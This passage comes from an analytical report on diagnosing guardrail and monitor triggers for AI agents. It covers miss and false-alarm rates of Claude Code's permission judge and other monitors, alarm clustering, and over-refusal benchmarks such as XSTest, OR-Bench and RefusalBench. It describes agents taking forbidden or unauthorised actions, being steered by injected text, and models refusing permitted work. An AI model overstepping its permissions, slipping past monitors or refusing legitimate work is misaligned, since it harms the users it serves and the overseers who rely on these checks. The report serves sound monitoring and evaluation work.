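Anthropic's March 2026 figures for Claude Code, a false-positive rate of 0.4% and a miss rate of 17%, are among the few from real use. The judge works in two stages. A fast first stage flags suspicious-looking actions, and a slower second stage reasons about them before blocking any. On 10,000 tool calls from Anthropic's own employees, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the 52 real cases of overreach. Adding the second stage removed most of the false alarms but raised the miss rate to 17%. On 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, it raised the miss rate from 1.8% to 5.7%.

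The 17% is uncertain because it rests on about nine missed actions. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic took the 52 cases from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the set leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed.

Anthropic has not said what share of its agents' actions are unwanted, so nobody outside the company can work out the judge's precision. The formula gives these values for three possible base rates:

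| Share of actions that are unwanted | Precision of first stage alone | Precision of both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.1% | 17% |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 68% |

The same judge could thus be wrong in almost every block for one customer and right in most blocks for another. False alarms also accumulate over a long task. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action, an agent that takes 200 harmless actions has about a 55% chance of at least one wrongful block, if the errors are independent. At Gusto, a payroll software company, about 10% of sessions contained a block, whether justified or not.

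In August 2026, Anthropic published newer figures for misses but not for false positives. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, had inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic improved the judge, the judge's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so the 7% does not apply to ordinary work.

An independent test from April 2026 produced much worse results. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately vague requests, such as cancelling old jobs on a system where similar jobs belonged to other people. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. The judge checked only 160 of them, because edits to files inside the project skip it by design. Of those 160, it blocked 22 of the 69 permitted actions (31.9%) and let through 64 of the 91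 forbidden ones (70.3%). Across all 253 actions, the false alarm rate was 19.8% and the miss rate was 81.0%. A language model labelled the actions, and a person who rechecked 50 of them agreed with 44 of the labels.

Of the judge's 49 blocks in this test, 27 were correct, a precision of 55%. But 57% of all the actions the judge evaluated were forbidden, so a blocked action was no more likely to be forbidden than one picked at random. Although 55% is far higher than the retailer's 1.8%, precision means little without the base rate. Ji and colleagues stress that their figures do not contradict Anthropic's, because their test focuses on cases close to the limit of what the user had permitted.

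Missing information can also cause false alarms. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command runs a program that secretly deletes or overwrites files, and 102 matching tasks in which the program is harmless. Claude Code's system, with another company's model as the judge, blocked 3.9% of the harmless tasks. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that applies written safety policies, blocked 15.7%. The researchers' own approver blocked 61.8% when it had only the text of the session. When they ran each command in an isolated copy of the system and gave the approver a report of what the command had done, it blocked only 1.0%, or one task.

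Another model, Qwen3Guard, blocked none of the harmless twins and none of the dangerous tasks. Even a 1% false-positive rate would mean about 1,000 false alarms a day at the retailer.

A model that does well on one test may do worse on another. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, tested whether guardrails allow an action when the requester has permission and block it otherwise. On 160 cases written in ordinary language, gpt-oss-safeguard made no mistakes. On 1,215 requests from public examples of access-control systems, it denied 174 of the 767 lawful ones, or 23%. In one case, it refused to let an employee view an expense claim she had submitted, although submitting it indirectly gave her permission. A general-purpose model, Qwen3.5-27B, denied only 10 lawful requests and wrongly approved one request. Adding gpt-oss-safeguard as a second reviewer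 removed the wrong approval but rejected another 171 lawful requests.

Some blocks involved no judgement. When Jing and colleagues asked a smaller model to set out its findings in a fixed structure, it failed to produce a usable decision in 117 to 124 of the 160 cases, depending on the run, and the system blocked the action each time.

Very low alarm rates seem possible. OpenAI uses a model to monitor its own coding agents, and SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the monitor covered tens of millions of runs in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, and none reached the highest level. That is at most about one run in 10,000, close to the rate the retailer would need, though OpenAI counted whole runs instead of single actions. Many of the alerts came from staff deliberately testing the system. The monitor flagged every case that employees reported separately,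 but nobody knows how many cases the employees and the monitor both missed.

### Reading a high count

A high count of false alarms does not by itself show that the rule is faulty or that the agent is misbehaving. A false-positive rate of 0.5% on the retailer's 100,000 daily actions produces 500 false alarms a day, and the rule may still be worth keeping. The total number of alarms is also very little evidence about the agent. The check would fire about 500 times a day if the agent never misbehaved, and about 518 times if it misbehaved twice as often as now. Day-to-day variation would hide that difference, since a count that averages 500 will often be 20 higher or lower by chance.

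The operator can learn more by comparing the count with the expected number of false alarms. People can estimate that number by labeling a random sample of the agent's ordinary actions, measuring how often the check fires on the harmless ones, and multiplying that rate by the daily traffic. At the retailer's rate, a sample of 10,000 harmless actions would contain about 50 false alarms, enough for a rough estimate. If the check then fires 2,000 times in a day instead of 500, something has changed, possibly the rule, the check, the customers' requests or the agent. The next step is to find out which triggers account for the increase.

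## Grouping triggers by rule, agent and date

A log entry normally records which rule fired, for which agent and when. An investigator with 2,000 triggers to explain can sort them by these details before opening any, and this often shows whether they have one source or many.

### Clustering alarms by what they share

IBM researchers worked on this problem around 2001, after one of the company's service divisions asked for help with intrusion detectors that raised thousands of alarms a day. Julisch argued in *Mining Alarm Clusters to Improve Alarm Handling Efficiency* that people should find and remove the root causes of alarms, such as a badly configured server that keeps sending odd messages. Julisch (2003) observed in *Clustering intrusion detection alarms to support root cause analysis* that a few dozen persistent root causes generally account for over 90% of a detector's alarms.

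The method assumes that alarms with the same cause look alike. A person first arranges the possible values of each attribute in a hierarchy, so that a timestamp belongs to Tuesday, Tuesday to workdays, and workdays to "any day". The person also sets a minimum group size. Dacier and Julisch (2003), in *Method, computer program element and a system for processing alarms*, a patent application, give the procedure:

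1. Count the alarms that fit each combination of attribute values. If some combination covers at least the minimum number, report it and stop.
2. Otherwise, find the most common value of each attribute and how many alarms it covers. Pick the attribute for which this number is lowest.
3. In every alarm, replace that attribute's value with the next more general one, and go back to step 1.

Suppose the refund shop has 300 triggers of its approval rule, records the agent, product and time of each, and sets the minimum group size at 100. No two triggers share a timestamp, so the method first generalises the time to a day of the week. The busiest day has only 60 triggers, so the method then groups the days into workdays and weekends. Workdays account for 230 triggers, the recalled heater for 140 and the busiest agent for 110, but no combination of a named agent, a product and a day type reaches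 100. The busiest agent's count is the lowest of the three, so the method replaces every agent's name with "any agent". The group for any agent, the heater and a workday contains 118 triggers, so the method stops. Somebody who knows about the recall could probably explain that group at once.

Dacier and Julisch look for groups of alarms that are as similar as possible. They measure the distance from an alarm to the group's description as the total number of steps up all the hierarchies. The best group has the smallest average distance among all groups of at least the minimum size. Finding it is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly, and they use the procedure above as an approximation. After finding one group, they set its alarms aside and look for the next.

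Dacier and Julisch grouped 156,380 alarms that a commercial detector had raised in one month, and the 13 largest groups covered 95% of them. Julisch also turned groups into filters, which removed up to 70% of later alarms. Al-Mamory and Zhang used a related method in *Intrusion detection alarms reduction using root cause analysis and clustering* and reduced alarms by about 74% on average over three datasets.

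A filter, however, leaves the cause in place and hides any attack that looks the same. Dacier and Julisch list filtering as only one response to a group, alongside blocking an attacker, correcting a configuration and repairing a compromised component. A person has to work out which one fits.

The method also misses attacks that set off fewer alarms than the minimum group size. With a minimum of 100, the nine real triggers among the retailer's 509 would not form their own group. Clustering is therefore better at finding faulty rules and checks than at finding rare misbehaviour. It helps with rare misbehaviour mainly by leaving fewer triggers to read individually.

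### Comparing rates by rule and by agent

The number of triggers in a group depends partly on how much work the agents do, so the table compares triggers per 1,000 attempted refunds. In this invented example, three agents each attempt 10,000 refunds in a month under the same three rules.

| Rule | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds above 200 dollars need approval | 40 | 41 | 39 |
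| Refunds to a different card need review | 2 | 2 | 30 |
| Customers' addresses stay inside the shop | 5 | 4 | 6 |

The approval rule fires on about 4% of every agent's attempts. Three agents with different models and instructions are unlikely to misbehave at the same rate, so the cause is probably something they have in common. That suggests the rule or its check, although the agents also share the shop's customers. An even rate does not prove that anything is wrong, since the rule may be working as intended.

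The card rule fires fifteen times as often for agent C as for the others. All three agents are subject to the same rule and check, so the investigator should start with C's model, instructions, tools and tasks. The address rule shows no clear difference between agents. Its rates correspond to 50, 40 and 60 triggers, and a spread at least that wide would occur by chance about one time in seven if the agents' true rates were equal.

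The totals alone would not have shown most of this. On two of the three rules, agent C triggers at about the same rate as the other agents, but across all rules it has 75 triggers per 1,000 attempts and each of the others has 47. A manager who read only the totals might decide that C is careless in general.

These comparisons assume that the triggers are separate events. If agent C retried one blocked refund 300 times, the 30 in the table would come from a single incident. Counting runs with at least one trigger avoids this.

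### The comparison as a model

With dozens of rules and agents, a table becomes hard to read, and it still leaves out differences in the work. A logistic model handles both problems. Let p be the probability that rule r fires when agent a attempts an action in a task of type t. Then

log(p / (1 − p)) = m + R(r) + A(a) + T(t) + I(r, a)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that the rule fires. On the right, m is a baseline and each other term raises or lowers the odds.

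| Term | Meaning of a large value | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|
| R, rule | The rule fires often for every agent | The specification: a check error, a faulty rule or an ambiguous rule |
| A, agent | The agent sets off all the rules more often | The agent, including its instructions and tools |
| T, task | This kind of work sets off triggers whoever does it | The tasks, and whether the rules suit them |
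| I, rule by agent | The agent sets off this rule more than the other terms predict | How this agent handles this rule |

In the example, the odds of a trigger under the approval rule are 0.97 times as high for agent C as for agent A. Under the card rule, they are 15.4 times as high. If agent A and the approval rule serve as the baseline and the agents do the same mix of work, the rule-by-agent term for C and the card rule is the logarithm of 15.4 / 0.97, or about 2.8. This difference between the rules is the table's strongest evidence of unwanted behaviour, though the data would look the same if someone had left the card rule out of C's instructions.

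The analyst can't tell from the model which agent is behaving properly. If agent C is the baseline, A and B have unusually low rates. Perhaps A and B wrongly turn away every customer whose card has expired, and only C tries to help. The model also has a separate term for every pair of rule and agent, so it fits a simple table like this one perfectly, and the good fit is not evidence for the diagnosis. The analyst should check whether the model fits much worse without the rule-by-agent terms.

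To account for the recalled heater case, the model needs one more term, for combinations of rule and task. The approval rule fires on recall refunds whichever agent handles them, but rarely on other refunds. This pattern suggests that the rule's author did not consider this kind of task.

### Shared models and harder tasks

An even rate across agents is weak evidence that the rule is faulty if the agents run on the same model. Suppose agents A, B and C share a model that accepts a customer's word that a supervisor has approved a payment. All three will break the approval rule at about the same rate, and the top row of the table will look the same as it does now. Their results are not independent, so the investigator should not count them as three separate pieces of evidence. Adding a term for the model does not help, because data from one model cannot show how another would behave.

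The shop could give the same work to an agent built on another company's model, or replay one of the cases with several other models. But models from different companies may have learned the same habit from similar training data. If the agents instead share a badly written instruction, the even rate correctly indicates a fault in the specification, but that fault is in the instruction, and the approval rule may be sound.

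Differences between agents can mislead too, because a shop may give one agent harder work. In this second invented example, agent E handles most of the disputes.

| | Routine refunds | Disputed refunds | All refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent D | 45 triggers in 9,000 (0.5%) | 50 in 1,000 (5%) | 95 in 10,000 (0.95%) |
| Agent E | 8 triggers in 2,000 (0.4%) | 320 in 8,000 (4%) | 328 in 10,000 (3.3%) |

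Agent E has a lower trigger rate than D on both kinds of work, but its overall rate is more than three times as high, an example of Simpson's paradox. The task term in the model corrects for this if the log records the type of task and both agents do some of each. If E handled every dispute and D none, the model could not separate the agent's effect from the task's, and the shop would have to swap some of their tasks, preferably at random.

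The analyst should label the type of task from the customer's request. If the labels come from the agent's actions, for instance by calling every run with a second card a "card dispute", the task term may include effects of the agent's misbehaviour.

The size of a difference helps show whether hidden task difficulty could explain it. For one unrecorded kind of task to produce all of agent C's fifteenfold excess, it would have to be at least fifteen times as common in C's work as in the others' and raise the trigger rate at least fifteenfold. That would be surprising if the shop assigned customers at random, but quite likely if it sent everyone with a lost card to C. A twofold difference is weaker evidence against the agent, because a kind of task that was less concentrated in the agent's work and had a smaller effect on the trigger rate could explain it.

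### Dates of changes

Comparing trigger rates over time can separate causes that a single month's table mixes together. Suppose the card rule fired on 2 of every 1,000 attempts for all three agents until 9 March. On that day the shop replaced agent C's model, and C's rate rose to 30 per 1,000 while A and B, still on the old model, stayed at 2. A new kind of customer or an edit to the shared check is an unlikely explanation, because either would probably have changed the rates for A and B too. If a programmer had edited the card rule on 9 March instead, the rate should have jumped for all three agents, and only for that rule.

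If the shop made both changes on the same day, the dates don't help much. Operators can avoid this by changing one thing at a time, or by giving the new model to one agent first. They also need a list of changes they did not make themselves. For instance, a customer who compared trigger rates across March to August 2026 could mistake Anthropic's updates to its judge in that period for a change in the agents.

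A rule edit is easier to test than a model change, because the old and new versions of the rule can both run on the same stored actions. If the new version fires on 300 actions that the old version passed, the edit alone accounts for those 300 triggers.

A jump in triggers on one date shows what changed, but the change may not be the fault. An edit to a rule may have closed a gap, so that the check now catches refunds that an agent splits into three parts to stay under the limit. The additional triggers would then come from unwanted behaviour that had been going on for months. Or the old model may have passed every expensive refund to a person, while the new one handles recall refunds itself, as its instructions require. The triggers would start on the day the new model arrived, but the fault would be in an approval rule that had never suited recalls.

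### Sorting denied access on Android phones

Access control researchers face almost the same question as someone investigating guardrail triggers. SEAndroid, the version of SELinux for Android phones, denies and logs any access that its policy does not permit. A denial may mean that the policy is too strict, perhaps because engineers wrote it before a legitimate program changed, or that an attacker is trying to take over the phone. A standard tool, audit2allow, can turn denials into new permissions. Engineers who use it without checking the denials are treating every one as a fault in the policy, and could grant attackers the access they wanted.

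In *EASEAndroid* (2015), Wang, Enck and colleagues built a system that tries to separate the two cases and tested it on 1.3 million logs collected from Samsung devices during 2014. According to Wang's *Automatic Generation, Refinement and Analysis of Security Policies* (2016), the logs contained over 14 million denials, or about 145,000 distinct events once duplicates were removed. Generalising these events, for example by treating all third-party apps' process folders as one, reduced them to 3,530 patterns. Each pattern consists of a program, an operation, the object it acts on, and the security labels of the program and the object.

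EASEAndroid started with the existing policy, which had 5,094 permissions and 59 explicit prohibitions, and with 17 patterns from nine known attack tools. It then classified new patterns in three ways:

- It compared programs and their actions. If most of the programs that performed a new action were already known to be malicious, it classified the action as malicious, and it judged new programs by their known actions in the same way.
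- It measured how close a pattern was to an existing rule. If the policy let a program write to a file but omitted permission to append to it, an attempt to append was probably harmless. A pattern close to a prohibition was probably malicious.
- It looked for patterns that often occurred within ten minutes of each other, because one task or one attack usually involves several steps.

The system accepted a classification from any one method if it met a strict threshold. At looser thresholds, it needed two methods to agree and the third not to disagree. It added the accepted classifications to its existing data and repeated the process until there were no new ones.

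EASEAndroid correctly classified 336 patterns as harmless and 2,182 as malicious. It got 106 wrong and left 906 unclassified. Matching the logs against the known attack tools would have identified 242. Wang checked the classifications against a later, human-written version of the policy and consulted experienced analysts. The figures therefore measure agreement with experts, who could also have been wrong.

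Wang also varied the thresholds. The third row shows the setting behind the main results.

| Threshold | Left unclassified | Errors among patterns called malicious | Errors among patterns called harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loosest | 8.8% | 37.0% | 41.4% |
| Moderate | 23.4% | 8.7% | 11.1% |
| Strict | 25.7% | 3.2% | 9.2% |
| Strictest | 37.7% | 2.7% | 0% |

The last column matters most to anyone who wants to relax a rule, because an attack that the system classifies as harmless could end up being permitted. To avoid those errors, the system left more than a third of the patterns for people to classify. It also used its earlier errors as evidence in later rounds, so the number of patterns wrongly classified as malicious grew from four in February to 72 by December.

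Some harmless patterns were easy to understand once grouped. Nine of them involved parts of Android, such as the program that manages the screen, reading time-zone files. The policy was plainly too strict there, but the files shared a general label with much else on the phone, so allowing access to everything with that label would have been too permissive.

One kind of attack looked at first like a fault in the policy. Two of the methods classified a pattern as malicious, but the third classified it as harmless because it closely resembled something the policy allowed. The program had the wrong security label. Untrusted apps were trying to move into more privileged categories, and when they succeeded, their requests looked almost legitimate. Similarly, when an agent's action only just breaks a rule, the guardrail trigger can look like the result of a faulty rule even though the agent is misbehaving.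 For example, an agent that has obtained someone else's credentials may take actions that would be nearly normal for their owner.

The policy on these phones did not change during 2014, so no edit to a rule can explain the new patterns. Between June and December the number of correctly identified harmless patterns rose by 24, from 312 to 336, while malicious ones rose by 604. Legitimate software had produced most of its patterns by the middle of the year, whereas attackers kept trying new things. After introducing an agent, a guardrail's operator might similarly expect a badly fitting rule to produce a burst of triggers that soon become repetitive. If new kinds of trigger keep appearing under an unchanged rule, the agents or the people who send them text deserve a closer look.

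Wang found a high share of malicious patterns, while Yang and colleagues found that about half of a research centre's alerts were benign triggers. These shares are not directly comparable, because Wang counted each pattern once, whether it occurred on one phone or thousands, and Yang and colleagues counted every alert. A guardrail log can also give opposite impressions, depending on whether the analyst counts triggers or kinds of trigger.

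Even with a perfect classifier, someone would still have had to decide whose intent counted. Some of the denied apps altered scores in other companies' games or gave owners full control of their own phones. Phone owners wanted these features even though the game developers did not. Wang concluded that policy analysts have to make the final decision.

Later tools examine the policy itself, which can expose rules too loose to produce denials. Wang's second system, SPOKE, ran 665 tests of a phone maker's security features and recorded which accesses the features needed. The tests showed no need for 320 of the 1,356 related rules. Missing tests could explain some of those, but the engineers confirmed that the system had found excessive permissions. *SEPAL* (2021) uses a trained model to judge phone makers' customised rules, and was on average 15% more accurate than EASEAndroid.

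### Judging violations in groups

Programmers who verify software face a smaller version of this problem. A specification might require that a program close every file it opens. A verification tool reports the runs that break this requirement. A person then has to read those runs, which may number in the hundreds or thousands, and decide whether the program or the specification is wrong.

Ammons, Mandelin and colleagues built Cable, a tool that groups very similar traces so that a person can judge each group at once (*Debugging Temporal Specifications with Concept Analysis*, 2003). They tried it on specifications from Strauss, a program that infers rules by observing working software (Ammons, *STRAUSS*, 2003). On average, people needed to make fewer than a third as many decisions as they would have by examining every trace, and in one case they needed 28 instead of 224.

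Concept analysis, the technique behind Cable, starts from a list of features for each item. For each set of features, it groups all the items that have every feature in the set. Groups with more features in common sit inside groups with fewer, so a person can start with a large group and move to smaller ones when its members differ.

For the refund agent, the features could be facts about the order and steps in the trace, such as looking up the order, searching for an approval or reading an attachment. Suppose 60 runs triggered the approval rule. In 35 of them, the product was under recall and the agent paid at once, as instructed, so a reviewer can decide once for all 35 that the rule is faulty. In another 12, the agent found an approval that belonged to a different order, which is an honest mistake. In the other 13, the agent never searched for an approval, and no recall applied.

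A reviewer who reads a few of those 13 might find that some agents had opened a letter claiming that a supervisor had already agreed, while others had paid without opening one. The reviewer would then need to split the group by whether the agent read an attachment, since the first set suggests manipulation by outside text and the second may be disregard for the rule. If the reviewer had read only one trace and applied its verdict to all 13, the shop would have fixed the wrong thing for some of them. It is safer to read several randomly chosen traces from each group before giving the whole group one verdict.

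## Testing for overbroad rules with matched pairs of requests

Grouping triggers can identify a rule that fires unusually often, but it can't show whether that rule catches too much. A matched pair can help show this by testing two cases that look alike, one that the operator would allow and one that the operator would stop. If the check stops both, it is probably reacting to something they share rather than to what the rule is about.

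The method comes from research on over-refusal, where a language model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. When researchers asked Meta's Llama 2 where to buy a can of coke, it replied that it could not help people obtain illegal drugs. Over-refusal is the best-measured case of an overbroad rule, because anyone can send the same requests to many models and count the refusals, whereas guardrail logs are usually private.

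### XSTest and OR-Bench

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that share vocabulary with dangerous ones, with 25 questions for each of ten types, including words with two meanings, figures of speech, violence in video games, and private details of fictional characters. The researchers then made the smallest edits that would turn these into clearly unsafe questions, so that "kill a Python process" (stop a running program) became "kill a person". There are only 200 unsafe questions because some are paired with two safe ones.

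Three of the researchers labelled the responses by hand as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal, with two labels for each response. In a partial refusal, a model might decline to discuss killing time at the airport and then suggest ways to pass the time there. Software that searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry" ranked the models in the same order, but it counted one GPT-4 answer as a refusal because the answer began with condolences for a dead hamster.

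Two error rates summarise the results:

over-refusal rate = harmless requests refused / all harmless requests

miss rate = harmful requests answered / all harmful requests

The table counts partial refusals as refusals and adds two imaginary programs for comparison.

| Model | Harmless requests refused (of 250) | Over-refusal rate | Harmful requests answered (of 200) | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
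| Program that refuses everything | 250 | 100% | 0 | 0% |
| Llama 2 with its original standing instructions | 149 | 59.6% | 0 | 0% |
| Llama 2 without them | 74 | 29.6% | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 21 | 8.4% | 1 | 0.5% |
| Mistral 7B with safety instructions | 47 | 18.8% | 7 | 3.5% |
| Mistral 7B without them | 4 | 1.6% | 128 | 64% |
| Program that answers everything | 0 | 0% | 200 | 100% |

Judging by the harmful requests alone would rank the program that refuses everything above GPT-4, while judging by the harmless ones alone would favor the unguarded Mistral model, which gave out recipes for illegal drugs. Youden's J combines the two error rates by subtracting both from 1. It is 0 for both imaginary programs, 0.40 for Llama 2 with its original instructions and 0.91 for GPT-4. J treats the two errors as equally bad, which may not suit an operator, so an evaluation should report both rates alongside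 it.

Other summary scores can hide the problem. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, examined a dataset of 731 agent steps, 525 of them labelled unsafe. A rule that flags every step scores 0.84 out of 1 on F1, which combines precision with the share of unsafe steps caught, but its J is 0.

Röttger and colleagues attributed over-refusal to particular words. Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 questions about violent or unfair acts in harmless settings, such as killing someone in the game Call of Duty, although its replies mostly acknowledged the setting. Words like "killing" may have appeared almost entirely in harmful requests during its safety training, but the researchers could not confirm this because Meta had not published the training data.

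*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the writing of test requests. A model with few restrictions wrote harmful requests in ten categories, then rewrote each as five requests meant to look harmful but be safe. Three other models voted on whether each rewrite was safe. This produced 80,000 safe requests, including a hard subset of about 1,000 that at least three leading models had refused, and a separate set of 600 harmful requests. The rewrites change far more than XSTest's minimal edits do, so it is harder to tell which feature caused a refusal.

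Across 32 models, the rank correlation between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones was 0.89, so most models were safer only because they refused more of everything. An early version of GPT-3.5 refused 57.4% of the hard subset of harmless requests. A later version refused 12.7% of them, but only 62% of the harmful requests. Claude 3 Opus refused 91.0% of the hard subset and GPT-4o refused 6.7%. These rates are a poor guide to how often the models refuse in ordinary use, because Cui and colleagues chose the hard requests from those that had provoked refusals.

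### Over-refusal in 2026

Current models rarely refuse XSTest's safe questions, but some still block a lot of legitimate work in biology and computer security. The refusals increasingly come from a separate classifier rather than the model itself.

In August 2026, Jordan sent requests from ten public test sets to six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google (*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, 2026). The paper's table separates refusals that the models wrote from requests that Anthropic's classifier stopped before Claude Opus 5 finished answering.

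| Test set | Refusals written by the models, lowest to highest | Written by Opus 5 | Blocked by Opus 5's classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, safe questions | 0.4–2.8% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| OR-Bench, hard subset | 6.2–32.8% | 6.2% | 17.4% |
| FalseReject, a newer set of harmless requests | 15.2–45.2% | 15.7% | 13.0% |
| HarmBench, harmful requests | 59.7–98.4% | 59.7% | 34.6% |

Opus 5 seems to refuse unusually few requests, harmless or harmful, if only its written refusals are counted. Opus 5 and the classifier together stopped 23.6% of the harmless requests (the hard OR-Bench set) and 94.3% of the harmful ones (HarmBench). Anyone investigating a guardrail trigger likewise needs to know which component stopped the action, because changing the agent's instructions won't affect a classifier that acts before the agent does.

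Biology shows how far apart current models are. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, wrote 47 sets of three protein-design requests. Within each set the task stays the same, but the target protein comes from a human, from a dangerous germ, or from an organism or toxin in the highest risk group, where research is "dual-use" because it could also help an attacker. They tested 19 models in May 2026, including these:

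| Model | Human-protein requests refused | Dual-use requests refused | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 |

Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use request, so Opus 4.7 could not refuse more of them, but it refused more than twice as many harmless requests. In 99.8% of the 2,223 refusals from Anthropic's models, the reason given was a general safety policy. Weidener and colleagues take this as a sign of a filter with a few standard replies.

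Companies report mixed progress with their own models. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 very rarely refuses harmless requests on topics such as user wellbeing and bias. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests of its coding agent, however, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. Anthropic deliberately left a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at hacking, and says its classifiers will keep blocking some benign uses.

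Such a margin can affect some users far more than others. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5's safeguards passed about 8% of the tasks in one general index to an older model. Another tester reported refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

### Writing pairs for the refund rule

To test a suspect rule, the investigator can start from a real trigger. They name the feature that the rule is about, copy the input that the check received, and change only that feature. Before anyone runs the check, the operator decides which version should pass. Only the check runs, so the agent doesn't have to repeat its work.

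These pairs test the online shop's rule that refunds above 200 dollars need a supervisor's approval:

| Feature that differs | Should pass | Should stop | What the check does | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount, with no approval | 200 dollars | 201 dollars | Stops both | Check error at the limit |
| Order that the approval belongs to | 340 dollars, approval for this order | 340 dollars, approval for another order | Passes both | The check tests only whether an approval is attached |
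| Reason for a 340-dollar refund, with no approval | Heater under recall | Heater that the customer no longer wants | Stops both | The check applies the written rule, but the rule is faulty |

The check stops both cases in the first and last rows, but the shop has to fix the code for one and the rule for the other. The middle row shows a gap that would never have appeared in the log.

This check is ordinary code that reads only an amount and an approval, so a customer's choice of words can't affect it. If the shop replaced it with a language model that also reads the conversation, the investigator would also need to test pairs of requests that differ only in an irrelevant detail and so have the same right answer. Suppose a customer wants 150 dollars back for a lamp that was a gift "for my supervisor", and a copy of the case says "for my sister". Both refunds should pass. If the model stops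 only the first, it is probably reacting to the word "supervisor". The investigator should also make the same edit in a 340-dollar case without approval, where the word might lead the model to allow a refund it should stop.

A check that blocks every request gets half the cases right in a set of matched pairs, so the investigator should count a pair as solved only if both results are correct. A language model may also give different results on the same input. Jordan took harmless requests that a model had refused and sent each one four more times. The four tries produced a mix of answers and refusals for 2% to 15% of these requests, depending on the model. Running each case several times shows whether a difference within a pair is larger than this variation.

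### Pair tests on guardrails for agents

Researchers also run XSTest on guardrails. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes a classifier that wrongly flagged only 4% of the safe questions. But a low false alarm rate on chat questions may not carry over to an agent's actions. In *Parallax* (2026), a guardrail on its strictest setting blocked 18 of 50 legitimate actions, such as writing files and sending emails. A classifier trained on the text of prompt injection attacks caused 14 of those blocks, each with a confidence of 1.00. On the default setting, which sends the affected kinds of action to a different check, the guardrail blocked none.

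The stage at which a check runs can also affect how often it raises false alarms. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) found that Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, raised false alarms in 18.4% of cases when it ran at a robot's planning stage and 2.7% at the perception stage. Test pairs should therefore reach the check in the same form and at the same stage as real actions.

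*Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain et al., 2026) is the closest study to the refund example. In it, a user asks an agent to send money to Alice. In one version the user supplies Alice's account number, and in another the agent looks it up with a banking tool. The user has authorised the same payment in both. In a third version, the agent sends the money to Mallory, which the user never authorised.

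Some guardrails look for prompt injection by estimating how much of the support for an action comes from the user and how much from outside text. Ahad and colleagues built 24 payment cases and scored them this way with two models. Looking up the account number made the payment seem more like an attack in all 24 cases with both models. On average, this harmless change moved the score about twice as far as changing the recipient did. The score therefore depends partly on where a fact came from, although it should depend on what the user authorised. A threshold that avoided every false alarm caught only 25% of the unauthorised actions with one model and 37.5% with the other.

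They also tested AgentWatcher, a guardrail that reasons about the outside text that influenced an action. When that text agreed with the user's request, it flagged 21 of the 24 unauthorised actions and four of the 24 authorised ones. When the text contradicted the user's request, it flagged all 48 actions, so a test with only unauthorised actions would have given it a perfect score.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger looked for surface cues in 64 agent steps from the AgentDojo benchmark, half of them safe. AgentDojo wraps injected text in a tag that reads "INFORMATION". In the full dataset, Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as the guardrail, blocked 74% of the safe steps that contained this tag and 0.4% of those without it. This gap suggests that the guardrail was reacting to the tag itself, though steps with the tag also differ in other ways.

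The researchers therefore edited one cue at a time. On the safe steps, Haiku's blocking rate fell from 53% to 36% when they reworded the tag, and rose to 76% when they replaced the tools' names with meaningless codes. As a control, they changed only the spacing, which lowered the rate by 3 points. Haiku blocked every unsafe step throughout. The same edits had almost no effect on GPT-5.6 Luna. The new tag described the text as untrusted outside content, so rewording it also changed some of the meaning. Nobody independently confirmed that the old labels were still correct for the edited steps. When a trigger log suggests that a keyword is causing the blocks, an investigator should test this by editing the word and rerunning the check.

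Refusals in chat are also a poor guide to what an agent will do once it has tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compares matched versions of the same request with and without tools, and counts forbidden actions instead of relying on what the model writes. Models that refused in chat did not reliably avoid those actions. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), three models went ahead with a tool call for 93–99% of harmless requests, but also for 21–44% of harmful ones. An agent may also decline only because it lacks a tool. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) counts these cases separately from refusals because of harm.

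### Labels, leaks and the mix of cases

The labels "safe" and "unsafe" depend on somebody's policy. RefusalBench's dual-use requests all have a legitimate research purpose, so a vaccine laboratory might think Grok was right to answer 18% of them. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 requests with no defensive or medical purpose. Kimi K2.6, which barely distinguished the risk levels in the main test, refused these every time, as did Grok and all four Claude models. Röttger and colleagues accept that a company may reasonably refuse some safe requests, such as how to stage a massacre for a television show, because attackers use fiction as a cover. A guardrail's operator has to supply the labels, and a case on which competent reviewers disagree can't be used to test the guardrail.

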